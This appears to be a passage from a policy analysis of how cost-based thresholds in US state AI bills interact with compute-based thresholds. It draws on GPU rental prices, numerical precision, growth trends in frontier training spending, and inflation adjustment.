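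The shortage also gave cloud companies more bargaining power. They had competed for customers when machines stood idle, but in 2026 they could choose their customers, ask for more money in advance and insist on longer contracts. At $1.70 an hour, rental income covers the $26,000 price of an H100 after 21 months of continuous use. At $2.35, it takes 15 months. This rough calculation ignores electricity, the rest of the server and idle time, so the real periods are longer. The chip was no faster in March than in October, and most of the extra 65 cents an hour on a chip already in place would have gone to its owner as profit.

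SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market, since it sells price data to investors and helps AI developers find chips to rent. In the same article, it predicted that rents were more likely to keep rising than to fall, and autumn prices bore this out, at least until November. Its account of the causes rests more on conversations with people in the market than on figures that outsiders can check. Companies unable to get enough newer chips were also reportedly turning to the H100.

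### What 10^26 operations cost

These rents can be used to price a training run of 10^26 operations, the size named in most of the bills. An H100 has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation it completes about 1.42 × 10^18 of them an hour, so the run takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 90 days on about 32,500 chips. The run costs $119 million at the October 2025 rent of $1.70 an hour and $165 million at the March 2026 rent of $2.35.

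In October, $100 million paid for 59 million hours on this chip, or 8.4 × 10^25 operations. In March it paid for 43 million hours, or 6.1 × 10^25 operations. The number of operations needed to reach a $100 million threshold on this chip therefore fell by about 28% in five months.

| Date | Price used | Source | H100 rent per hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations equivalent of $100 million |
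|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | One-year contract, midpoint | SemiAnalysis | $3.05 | $214 million | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | One-year contract, midpoint | SemiAnalysis | $2.35 | $165 million | 6.1 × 10^25 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis | $1.70 | $119 million | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | SemiAnalysis | $2.35 | $165 million | 6.1 × 10^25 |
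| September 2026 | Ornn's hourly price | 정 | $3.28 | $230 million | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| November 2026 | List price, reserved | Sarı | $3.26 | $229 million | 4.4 × 10^25 |
| November 2026 | List price, on demand | Sarı | $3.92 | $275 million | 3.6 × 10^25 |

The first four rows are comparable with one another. The last three use other kinds of prices, which tend to be higher than one-year contract prices, so they overstate the change since March.

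Suppose a developer plans a run of 7 × 10^25 operations under a law with a $100 million threshold and no operations test. If the run starts in October 2025, its deemed cost is $84 million and the law does not apply, but if the same run starts the following March, the deemed cost is $116 million and the law applies. Under a bill that uses market prices at the start of training, the deemed cost would still be $116 million even if the developer had signed a contract in October at the lower rent.

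The totals depend heavily on the assumed 40% utilisation. At October 2025 rents, 10^26 operations would cost about $240 million at 20% utilisation and $80 million at 60%, the two ends of Erben and colleagues' range, and less than $100 million at anything above 48%. The 28% fall does not depend on the assumption, because changing the utilisation changes the October and March figures in the same proportion.

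By 2026, a developer starting a large run might well have preferred Blackwell chips. The B200 can perform up to about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second, or 2.3 times as many as the H100. Its on-demand price on Sarı's November list was $7.99 an hour, about twice the H100's. If both chips reach 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations cost about $247 million on B200s and $275 million on H100s, so renting the newer chip on demand gave only about 12% more operations per dollar. Buying chips of the same generation brought a much larger gain, since the GB200 offered 76% more performance per dollar than the H100 on Epoch AI's measure.

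Customers who reserve chips in advance seem to get more of the benefit. The median reserved price of a B300 was $5.02, about one and a half times that of an H100. If the B300 is as fast as the B200 at 16-bit arithmetic, renting it on those terms costs about a third less per operation than renting an H100. This estimate is rough because the medians may come from different companies and combine contracts of different lengths. It suggests that better hardware was still making computing cheaper for some customers during the shortage, even though rents for each chip were rising.

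A forecast based only on purchase prices would have got the direction of H100 rents wrong between October 2025 and March 2026. If rents had fallen in line with the 45% annual improvement in what chip buyers got for a dollar, they would have gone from $1.70 to about $1.46, and $100 million would have bought 17% more operations.

Foley & Lardner advised its clients in July 2024 that $100 million would buy more computing over time, and for the next fifteen months it did. But the midpoint price for one-year H100 contracts was back at $2.35 in March 2026, the same as in the quarter when California's legislators added the $100 million threshold to SB 1047. Despite nearly two years of progress in chips, $100 million bought a developer renting H100s no more computing than it had at the start.

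## When a law has both a dollar test and an operations test, which one decides?

SB 1047 covered a model only if it passed both the operations test and the dollar test. For developers using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations on H100s cost more than $100 million throughout the period from 2023 to early 2026. Any model that passed the operations test therefore passed the dollar test too, and the swings in H100 rents would not have changed which of these developers' models the bill covered. Illinois' SB 3444 required a model to pass only one of the two tests. If its undefined "compute cost" meant market rent, the same swings would have moved its threshold between 4.7 × 10^25 and 8.4 × 10^25 operations.

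### "And", "or" and dollars alone

When a law joins the tests with "and", a model has to clear the harder one. When it joins them with "or", clearing the easier one is enough. In operations:

line with "and" = the higher of 10^26 and the operations equivalent of $100 million

line with "or" = the lower of 10^26 and the operations equivalent of $100 million

| H100 rent per hour | Line with dollars alone | Line with "and" | Line with "or" |
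|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.43 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| $1.70 (October 2025) | 8.4 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 8.4 × 10^25 |
| $2.35 (March 2026) | 6.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 6.1 × 10^25 |

If a law joins the two tests with "and", cheap computing raises the threshold above 10^26 operations, while expensive computing leaves it at 10^26. If the law uses "or", the dollar test has no effect when computing is cheap, because any run that costs $100 million has already passed 10^26 operations. When computing is expensive, the dollar test lowers the threshold below 10^26. Under a dollar test alone, as in Michigan, the number of operations needed to reach the threshold rises as computing gets cheaper and falls as it gets more expensive.

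California, New York and Massachusetts all chose to cover a full-sized model only if it met both the dollar test and the operations test. A chip shortage therefore could not bring a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations under the law. This did not hold for distilled models in New York, because the signed act gave them a $5 million test and no operations test of their own. On H100s, $5 million bought about 4.2 × 10^24 operations in October 2025 and 3.0 × 10^24 in March 2026.

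The Illinois bill was a liability shield, so a computing shortage that raised rents would have had the odd effect of extending its protection to smaller models. A model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would not have qualified at October's rent but would have at March's, provided the developer met the other conditions.

### The crossover price

An H100 takes about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, so that much training costs $100 million when an H100 rents for about $1.43 an hour. At lower rents, training reaches 10^26 operations before it costs $100 million. The dollar test then decides if the law requires both thresholds to be met, and the operations test decides if either is enough. At higher rents, the reverse is true.

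One-year contracts cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026 and $2.40 in April, so the operations test still decided under the "and" form that spring. This holds even at 60% utilisation, the top of the usual range, where the crossover is $2.14. That is below both prices, though above October 2025's $1.70.

Some customers may already have been paying less than $1.43. About a quarter of the prices SemiAnalysis surveyed from October to December 2025 were at or below $1.45, the lower end of its range. But SB 1047 used average market prices, so one developer's low price would not have changed its deemed cost.

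The crossover differs for each pair of thresholds. For SB 1047's fine-tuning thresholds, it is about 47 cents an hour, less than a third of the lowest midpoint rent.

### Eight-bit arithmetic

The crossover also depends on numerical precision, the number of bits used for each value. The bills count 8-bit and 16-bit operations alike, but chips perform 8-bit operations faster.

Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 3,958 trillion 8-bit ones. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a hardware reference page, explains that both figures assume "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero, and that the speeds are half as high without it. Mistakenly using the listed 16-bit figure in the cost formula would double the crossover price.

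Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles a chip's peak speed. If that also made training twice as fast, 10^26 operations would take about 35 million chip-hours, and the crossover would rise to about $2.85 an hour. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35, the run would cost about $82 million, so the dollar test would decide. A law that joins the two tests with "and" would then cover only runs above 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

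Real training runs gain less than that on this generation of chips. *TorchAO* (2025), a paper on software for low-precision training, reports speed-ups of up to 1.5 times for a model with 405 billion parameters on 512 H100s, and up to 1.43 times for a smaller model on 1,920 H200s. Converting numbers into the shorter format takes time. *LLMQ* (2025) found a gain of about 50% for sufficiently large models, but a limited benefit for small models, because work other than large matrix multiplications takes up much of their running time.

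Other developers gained even less. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) reports that 8-bit training improved utilisation by 15% for Ling-1T, a model with a trillion parameters. *Apertus* (2025) reports a gain of about 26% on a model with 8 billion parameters, but the model's errors rose substantially after 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) in the new format, and the team went back to 16-bit training.

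Applying these speed-ups to the H100 example gives the following crossovers. The last two columns show which test decides under "and".

| Case | Speed-up over 16-bit | Crossover rent | At $1.70 | At $2.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit training | none | $1.43 | Operations | Operations |
| *Every Activation Boosted* | 1.15 times | $1.64 | Operations | Operations |
| *Apertus* | 1.26 times | $1.80 | Dollars | Operations |
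| *TorchAO*, H200s | Up to 1.43 times | $2.04 | Dollars | Operations |
| *TorchAO*, H100s | Up to 1.5 times | $2.14 | Dollars | Operations |
| Full doubling | 2 times | $2.85 | Dollars | Dollars |

At October's rental price, a speed-up of about 19% is enough for the dollar test to decide. At March's price, the speed-up would have to be 65%, which is more than any of these teams measured. With a speed-up of 1.5 times, the midpoint of one-year contract prices was low enough for the dollar test to decide from the last quarter of 2024 until February 2026. A developer who trained efficiently in 8-bit during those months could have exceeded 10^26 operations without being covered by a law like SB 1047.

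Arithmetic precision affects how long a training run takes but not how many operations it uses. Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations at a rent of $1.70. In 16-bit arithmetic, the run costs $131 million and the law applies. In 8-bit arithmetic, at 1.5 times the speed, it costs about $87 million and the law does not apply, although the model has the same number of parameters and learns from the same data.

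The two versions may also perform almost equally well. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) compared 16-bit training with a newer 8-bit format and found that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, differed by less than 0.5%. That experiment simulated the format on older chips, and the Apertus team's experience shows that 8-bit training can go wrong. Still, a developer has an ordinary commercial reason to try it, since a run at 1.5 times the speed uses a third fewer chip-hours.

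Newer chips raise the crossover further. According to the MXFP8 paper, the format has twice the throughput of 16-bit arithmetic on Blackwell chips. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports 37,877 tokens a second per chip with 4-bit arithmetic on the GB200, compared with 18,812 in 16-bit. The 16-bit runs reached 43.6% utilisation, which implies a crossover of about $3.92 an hour. Doubling the speed raises it to about $7.90. In November 2026, Sarı's median price for reserving a B300, a related chip, was $5.02, between the two crossovers. These speeds come from a short stretch of training, so they do not show that a developer could train a frontier model this way from start to finish.

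If a run's cost is close to $100 million, the choice of rental price matters as much as the choice of number format. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). If 8-bit arithmetic fully doubled the speed, 10^26 operations would cost $96 million at the first price and $124 million at the second.

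Numerical precision would also have affected other parts of SB 1047. The bill, archived in AGORA as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), capped fines for the most serious violations at 10% of the deemed computing cost, or 30% for repeat violations, so faster arithmetic would have lowered the caps. It also put duties on operators of computing clusters with a "theoretical maximum" of at least 10^20 operations a second, but didn't specify a number format. Reaching that threshold takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, but only half as many at their 8-bit peak.

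### One model, twelve months or a lifetime

A dollar test also needs a period for counting spending. SB 1047's test applied to each model separately, so a developer could train ten models at $90 million each without meeting the test. Michigan's bill counts spending over the preceding 12 months, and New York's original act counted everything a developer had ever spent on training frontier models.

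Larch is an invented company that makes general-purpose models and spaces its projects evenly through each year. In this example, 10^26 operations always cost $120 million.

| Year | What Larch trains | SB 1047 | Michigan bill | Original RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six models of its own at $20 million each | Not covered | Covered: $120 million in 12 months | Not covered: no frontier models |
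| 2 | Three models distilled from a rival's frontier model, $20 million each | Not covered | Not covered: $60 million | Not covered: $60 million in total |
| 3 | Three more distilled models, $20 million each | Not covered | Not covered: $60 million | Covered: $120 million in total |
| 4 | One model of its own at $150 million | Covered | Covered: $150 million | Covered: $270 million in total |
| 5 | Nothing | Year 4 model still covered | Not covered: $0 | Covered: $270 million in total |

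The entries show Larch's position at the end of each year. Larch spends the same amount in years 2 and 3 but becomes a large developer in New York only in year 3, because the total carries over from year to year. In year 5 Michigan's duties lapse, but California would still have required a yearly audit and, for as long as the model remained in use, a yearly statement of compliance.

New York's duties could also pass to someone else. Under the New York State Senate print that became law, a person who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model from a developer that kept none became the large developer, even if that person had spent nothing on training. The act did not deduct the model's cost from the seller's total, so if the seller later trained another frontier model, the old spending would presumably still have counted.

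A lifetime total also combines dollars that bought different amounts of computing. On H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, $60 million paid for about 2.8 × 10^25 operations in early 2023 and 5.0 × 10^25 in October 2025. The act would have counted the $60 million the same way at either date, so no single number of operations corresponds to its $100 million total.

### What California's agency could change

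Under SB 1047, the Government Operations Agency could revise the number of operations only with the approval of a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, and it could not change the $100 million threshold.

The dollar test therefore limited how far the agency could widen the law. If rents had been $2.35 and developers had used 16-bit arithmetic, cutting the operations test to 10^25 would have lowered the law's threshold only to 6.1 × 10^25 operations. With a full doubling from 8-bit arithmetic, the dollar test would already have set the threshold at 1.2 × 10^26, so the cut would have had no effect.

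The bill nonetheless required the agency to ensure that the definition applied to models posing a significant risk of critical harm. The agency had to consider, among other evidence, the computing used to train "covered models" that someone had identified as reasonably likely to cause such harm. A dangerous model that cost $60 million would not have been a covered model, so it would have fallen outside both that category of evidence and the agency's reach.

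## How quickly does the frontier leave a dollar line behind?

Each year, the largest training runs use about five times as many operations as the year before and cost about 3.5 times as much. Because computing gets cheaper, a fixed $100 million threshold falls behind them a little more slowly than a fixed number of operations does. It loses that advantage when rents don't fall, and H100 rents were no lower in March 2026 than in mid-2024.

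### The drift formula

Suppose that the computing used in the largest training run grows by a factor g each year, and that the number of operations a dollar buys grows by a factor h. An operations line stays where it is, so the ratio of the frontier to the line grows by g a year. In terms of operations, a dollar line rises by h a year, so the ratio grows by only g/h:

frontier ÷ operations line after t years = starting ratio × g^t

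frontier ÷ dollar line after t years = starting ratio × (g/h)^t

The quotient g/h is also the yearly growth of spending on the largest run, since the price of computing cancels out.

Because growth compounds, the natural way to measure how much of the drift a dollar line offsets is to count doublings. If g is 5, the frontier doubles 2.32 times a year. If h is 1.45, the dollar line doubles 0.54 times a year, or 23% as often. In general, this share is ln h / ln g.

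The table assumes the largest run starts at the threshold. The first row uses round illustrative values, and the others use the current growth rate of training compute with different assumptions about price.

| Case | g | h | Above operations line after 3 years | Above dollar line after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Share of drift absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 4.5 | 1.45 | 91 times | 3.1 times | 9.6 times | 30 times | 25% |
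| Prices follow chip purchases, 2023 to 2025 | 5 | 1.45 | 125 times | 3.4 times | 12 times | 41 times | 23% |
| Prices follow H100 rents, early 2023 to October 2025 | 5 | 1.25 | 125 times | 4 times | 16 times | 64 times | 14% |
| Flat rents | 5 | 1 | 125 times | 5 times | 25 times | 125 times | None |

Based on chip purchase prices, the frontier takes about 17 months to reach ten times a line set in operations and about 22 months to reach ten times a line set in dollars. Indexing the line to hardware prices therefore delays each tenfold gap by about five months.

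The last two rows are closer to how the bills would have worked, since most of them value training at market rents for computing. If rents stay flat, the cost counted under those bills for the largest run grows fivefold a year, even if the developer buys its own chips and its actual spending grows more slowly.

Rents can also rise, and then the frontier leaves a dollar line behind faster than an operations line. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that GPU-hour prices rose about 30% in the first months of the year. If a full year brought the same increase, h would be 0.77 and the frontier would gain 6.5-fold on a dollar line, compared with fivefold on an operations line. The article names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of the shortage. If that is right, g and h are not independent, because the leading developers bid up rents when they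 expand fastest. A dollar line then buys fewer operations while the frontier is rising.

### Growth in computing and in spending

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, the computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second implies that computing per dollar is growing 1.43-fold a year, close to the 1.45-fold that Epoch AI found for chip purchases. The agreement is reassuring, although the figures come from Epoch AI's own overlapping data.

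Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year for the growth of training compute. After three years at those rates, the frontier would be at 64 to 216 times an operations line. If h is 1.45, it would be at 21 to 71 times a dollar line. The share that the dollar line absorbs varies much less, from 27% at fourfold growth to 21% at sixfold growth.

Estimates of spending growth vary more, and their disagreement matters more than the choice between 45% and 49% for chip prices. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 models that were among the ten largest at their release and found that the cost of hardware and energy for the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Valuing the same kind of models at cloud rental prices gave 2.5-fold, with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 3.1. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed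 compute thresholds?* (2025) used about threefold a year for the cost of the hardware behind the largest run. If frontier spending starts at a dollar line, after three years it will be 14 times that amount at 2.4-fold annual growth, 27 times at threefold and 43 times at 3.5-fold.

Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that it had limited data on closed frontier models released after early 2025. The fivefold rate therefore mainly reflects the years before that, and applying it to 2026 is an extrapolation.

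### What recent frontier runs cost

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run. Most available figures are outsiders' estimates, and the few company statements are vague.

| Model | Training operations (estimated) | Cost of final run | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | Estimate by Cottier and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (Google) | 5 × 10^25 | $30 million | Estimate by Cottier and colleagues |
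| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.6 × 10^25 | A few tens of millions of dollars | Company statement |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10^25 | A few tens of millions of dollars | Company statement |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10^26 | $490 million | Estimate by Epoch AI |

The cost figures for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra cover wear on the developer's own hardware plus electricity. Cottier and colleagues found that using rental prices instead gave totals about twice as high on average, so under a rule based on rental prices, like SB 1047's, the deemed cost of GPT-4 might have been around $80 million. The figures for Claude are company statements reported in Epoch AI's list of large models. Epoch used the stated cost of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to estimate that its training took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

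Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. The cost estimate is based on 246 million H100-hours at about $2 an hour. Epoch AI warns that the number of hours is quite uncertain because it rests largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. On these figures, Grok 4's training cost was 4.9 times a $100 million threshold, and its computation was five times a threshold of 10^26 operations. Any law that adopted either threshold after mid-2025 would therefore have started well behind the frontier, and the multiples in the drift table would add to that initial gap.

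Comparing Grok 4 with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, gives a rough check on the formula. Training Grok 4 took about 24 times as many operations and cost about 12 times as much. A dollar line would therefore have absorbed about 21% of the drift between the two models, close to the 23% calculated from the trends. Two models are very little evidence, but this comparison does not depend on a fitted curve.

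No training run since Grok 4 has a much higher public cost estimate. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the cost of the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. At 2.4-fold growth a year, it would have grown about 18-fold, and at 3.5-fold about 65-fold. Either growth slowed sharply after Grok 4 or the largest recent runs are missing from the database. The second seems more likely, because the leading developers now disclose little and their total spending on computing is rising fast.

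If the cost kept growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $490 million, the largest training run of November 2026 would cost about $2.6 billion. Jeetu Patel, the president of Cisco, put the cost of training a frontier model higher, at $3 billion to $5 billion, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese financial news item *一个闭源AI模型烧掉50亿美元，可能几个月后就过时*. Cisco sells networking equipment for data centres and does not train frontier models, and Patel may have meant the whole cost of development instead of the final run.

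Executives of AI companies have also misjudged the cost of training runs. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. But *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent only about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs of all its released models. It spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development that year, so someone forecasting a billion-dollar run could easily have confused the cost of the run with the cost of the whole project.

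### How many models and developers end up above the line

The widening gap between the dollar line and the frontier matters mainly because smaller models fall into it. The available forecasts count models by operations, not cost. A forecast for 10^26 operations is still a fair guide to a $100 million line, because $100 million bought somewhat less than 10^26 operations on H100s in late 2025 and early 2026, so a law with only a dollar test would cover slightly more models than the forecast suggests.

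The most detailed forecast is Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They start by assuming that the total computing available for AI grows 4.1-fold a year. This is a weighted average of 3.4-fold, from an analysis of chip supply and data-centre construction, and 6.3-fold, the annual growth in total training compute between 2017 and 2023. They give the first rate three times the weight of the second and admit that the weighting is subjective.

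Kumar and Manning then assume that 40% of this computing goes into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The largest run of each year takes between about 5% and 50% of the training total. They divide the total among models of different sizes according to the pattern of past years. Models within a factor of ten of the largest take roughly 90% of training compute, models ten to a hundred times smaller than the largest take about 9%, and the shares keep shrinking for smaller models. The simulation adds models to each size group until it has used up the group's computing. They run it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

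| By the end of | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | 90% interval for 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 | 3 to 11 | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 | 12 to 38 | 2 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 | 27 to 81 | 10 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 | 45 to 148 | 27 |

These are running totals, but the number of models added each year also grows. The median forecast is for 7 new models above 10^26 in 2025, 17 in 2026, 23 in 2027 and 34 in 2028. If a threshold instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models each year, though the 90% intervals run from 6 to 35. They suggest that regulators may prefer a steady caseload, but only if a model's danger depends on its size relative to the frontier.

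A dollar line falls between a fixed and a relative threshold, and their medians give a rough estimate of its position. If $100 million bought 10^26 operations in 2025 and buys 45% more each year, the line reaches about 3 × 10^26 in 2028. Interpolating between the forecasts for 10^26 and 10^27 gives the middle column below.

| Year | New models above 10^26 operations | New models above $100 million, with cheaper computing | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
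|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| 2026 | 17 | about 12 | 15 |
| 2027 | 23 | about 16 | 16 |
| 2028 | 34 | about 24 | 15 |

By the end of 2028, about 60 models would have exceeded the dollar line, a quarter fewer than the 81 that would have exceeded the operations line. The number exceeding the dollar line each year would still more than triple in three years. If rents stay flat, the first column applies to both lines.

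Kumar and Manning tested their method by "predicting" the years 2020 to 2023, and all the true counts fell within the 90% intervals. For 2023, the median prediction was 4 models above 10^25 operations, which matched the true count. They regard this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but it is weaker than it seems because they set up the method using data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they tested. Some of the intervals are also very wide, such as 36 to 128 models above 10^23 operations in 2023.

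Epoch AI's May 2025 forecast used the same database but a different method. It projected the size of the largest run from investment, chip prices and training length, then distributed a growing number of models below it. The median was about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by 2030. This growth is faster than in Kumar and Manning's forecast, which has only 47 models by the end of 2027. In Epoch AI's two more extreme scenarios, the total by 2030 would be 61 if investment stalled and only one or two developers stayed at the frontier, or 528 if investment boomed and spread across many developers.

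The limited evidence since then fits these forecasts. Epoch AI had counted 24 models above 10^25 operations at the end of 2024, one more than Kumar and Manning's median for that date, and its list had grown to 33 by mid-2025. At that pace the total would have reached about 42 by the end of the year, close to the median of 45. The mid-2025 list puts only two models above 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Epoch AI calls the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative and thinks the true one could be as low as 5 × 10^25. Several other models on the list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. Nobody outside the companies can therefore say whether the median forecast of 24 models above 10^26 at the end of 2026 is too high or too low.

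A single model near the line can be just as hard to place. Epoch AI inferred from benchmark scores that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train. At mid-2024 rental prices, that would have cost about $105 million on H100s running at 40% utilisation. But in Epoch AI's own checks, estimates of this kind were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, the cost could be as low as about $48 million or as high as about $230 million.

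Both forecasts also leave out models that the public never hears of, and Epoch AI's database includes only "notable" ones. The restriction to notable models matters less for a $100 million line than for a low line set in operations. Any model that cost more than $1 million to train counts as notable, so a publicly known model above $100 million should qualify. But the totals overstate how many models one state would have to supervise, since they include models that companies train and offer only in other countries.

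At least five developers were probably spending more than $100 million on a single training run by late 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The evidence for most of them is indirect. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, and 1% of that would pay for a $500 million training run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent publications, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Companies with such budgets are unlikely to keep their largest runs below $100 million.

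Below the frontier, a $100 million line still excludes serious competitors. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on research computing when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Over the twelve months covered, MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's. That comes to about $32 million and $27 million for all the models each company released in the period, so no single model can have come near $100 million.

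If spending at these companies also grew 3.5-fold a year, and MiniMax spent its whole $32 million on one model, that model would cross the line in about eleven months. Such developers would probably account for much of the growth in the number of covered models, because the leading companies are already above the line.

### If spending on training slows

Spending on the largest run cannot grow 3.5-fold a year for long. At that rate, it would rise from Grok 4's $490 million in July 2025 to $21 billion by mid-2028 and about $900 billion by mid-2031. The last figure is close to worldwide capital spending on AI in 2026, which Epoch AI expects to approach $1 trillion, or nearly 1% of global economic output.

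The leading developers have so far increased their computing faster than the supply of chips has grown by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips, weighted by power, at the end of 2025. If their computing quadruples each year while the world's triples, a 20% share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, the two companies' computing can grow only as fast as chip production. Continuing to quadruple it each year would then require the world to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

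The length of training runs may limit growth sooner. Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have become 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, and argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. On the current trend, developers would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and growth in spending from 3.5-fold to 2.5-fold. Neither rate would have to fall if developers used more chips at once, which they might do in response.

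Slower revenue growth could also limit spending. Epoch AI considers it natural to expect the leading developers' revenue growth to slow from threefold a year to twofold, then to 50%, and eventually to 20–30%, as they approach the size of the world's largest firms.

Growth in spending on computing showed little sign of slowing by late 2026. Anthropic's total was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Borrowing has not been much of an obstacle. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan. Google and Broadcom, which profit from supplying the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stopped. The article concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on growth.

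A single training run also uses only a small part of a leading developer's budget. Grok 4's estimated cost is about 3% of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2025. A developer could therefore keep enlarging its biggest run for some time after growth in its total budget slowed, although this would leave less computing for experiments and customers.

Once spending on the largest run slows, a dollar line performs much better relative to an operations line. The next table is again based on the assumptions that the frontier starts at the threshold and that a dollar buys 45% more operations each year.

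| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | Yearly growth in its operations | Above operations line after 3 years | Above dollar line after 3 years | Share of drift absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5-fold | 5.1-fold | 131 times | 43 times | 23% |
| Twofold | 2.9-fold | 24 times | 8 times | 35% |
| 20% | 74% | 5.3 times | 1.7 times | 67% |
| None | 45% | 3 times | Still at the line | 100% |

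The 20% row matches Epoch AI's median scenario for the years after 2030, when it expects shortages of power and chips to slow investment. A dollar line would therefore fall behind most slowly in the 2030s, but by then years of rapid growth would have left it far below the frontier. A slowdown would not close that gap. If spending grows 3.5-fold a year until mid-2028 and then levels off, the largest runs stay at about $21 billion, 210 times the threshold. Smaller developers can meanwhile catch up, so the number of covered models may keep rising even after spending on the largest runs stops growing.

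The frontier would move back towards the line only if spending fell, which could happen while models were still getting bigger. Suppose spending on the largest run fell by 20% a year from Grok 4's $490 million and computing became 45% more cost-effective each year. The largest run would then use 16% more operations every year. After about seven years it would take 1.4 × 10^27 operations, nearly three times as many as Grok 4, but cost less than $100 million, so a law with that threshold would no longer apply to any new model.

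## What does adjusting the line for inflation change?

Adjusting a $100 million threshold for inflation raises it by about 3% a year, which is small compared with the swings in computing prices. When computing is getting cheaper, a fixed $100 million buys more operations each year, and an inflation-adjusted threshold buys even more.

### What California's clause would have done

The text of SB 1047 archived by AGORA adjusts the threshold every year from 1 January 2026 by the change in the California Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers, which tracks what urban households in the state pay for ordinary goods and services. It rounds the adjusted threshold to the nearest $100. The clause refers to "the dollar amount" in the singular, but it presumably also applies to the $10 million fine-tuning threshold.

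According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *California Consumer Price Index (1955-2026)* (2026), the index averaged 341.951 in 2024 and 352.508 in 2025. The first adjustment would therefore have been:

$100,000,000 × 352.508 ÷ 341.951 = $103,087,300

The fine-tuning threshold would have become $10,308,700. The wording could also be read to mean the change from December 2024 to December 2025, which gives $103,208,900 for the main threshold. In June 2026 the index was 3.4% higher than a year earlier. If the 2026 average rises by the same percentage, the main threshold would reach about $106.6 million in January 2027.

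Rounding to the nearest $100 is more precise than this purpose needs. At the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour, $100 pays for about 43 hours on one H100, while the whole threshold pays for more than 40 million hours. The first adjustment would have raised the number of operations the threshold could buy at that rent from 6.1 × 10^25 to 6.2 × 10^25. It would also have raised the crossover rent, below which the dollar test determines which models the bill covers, by about four cents an hour.

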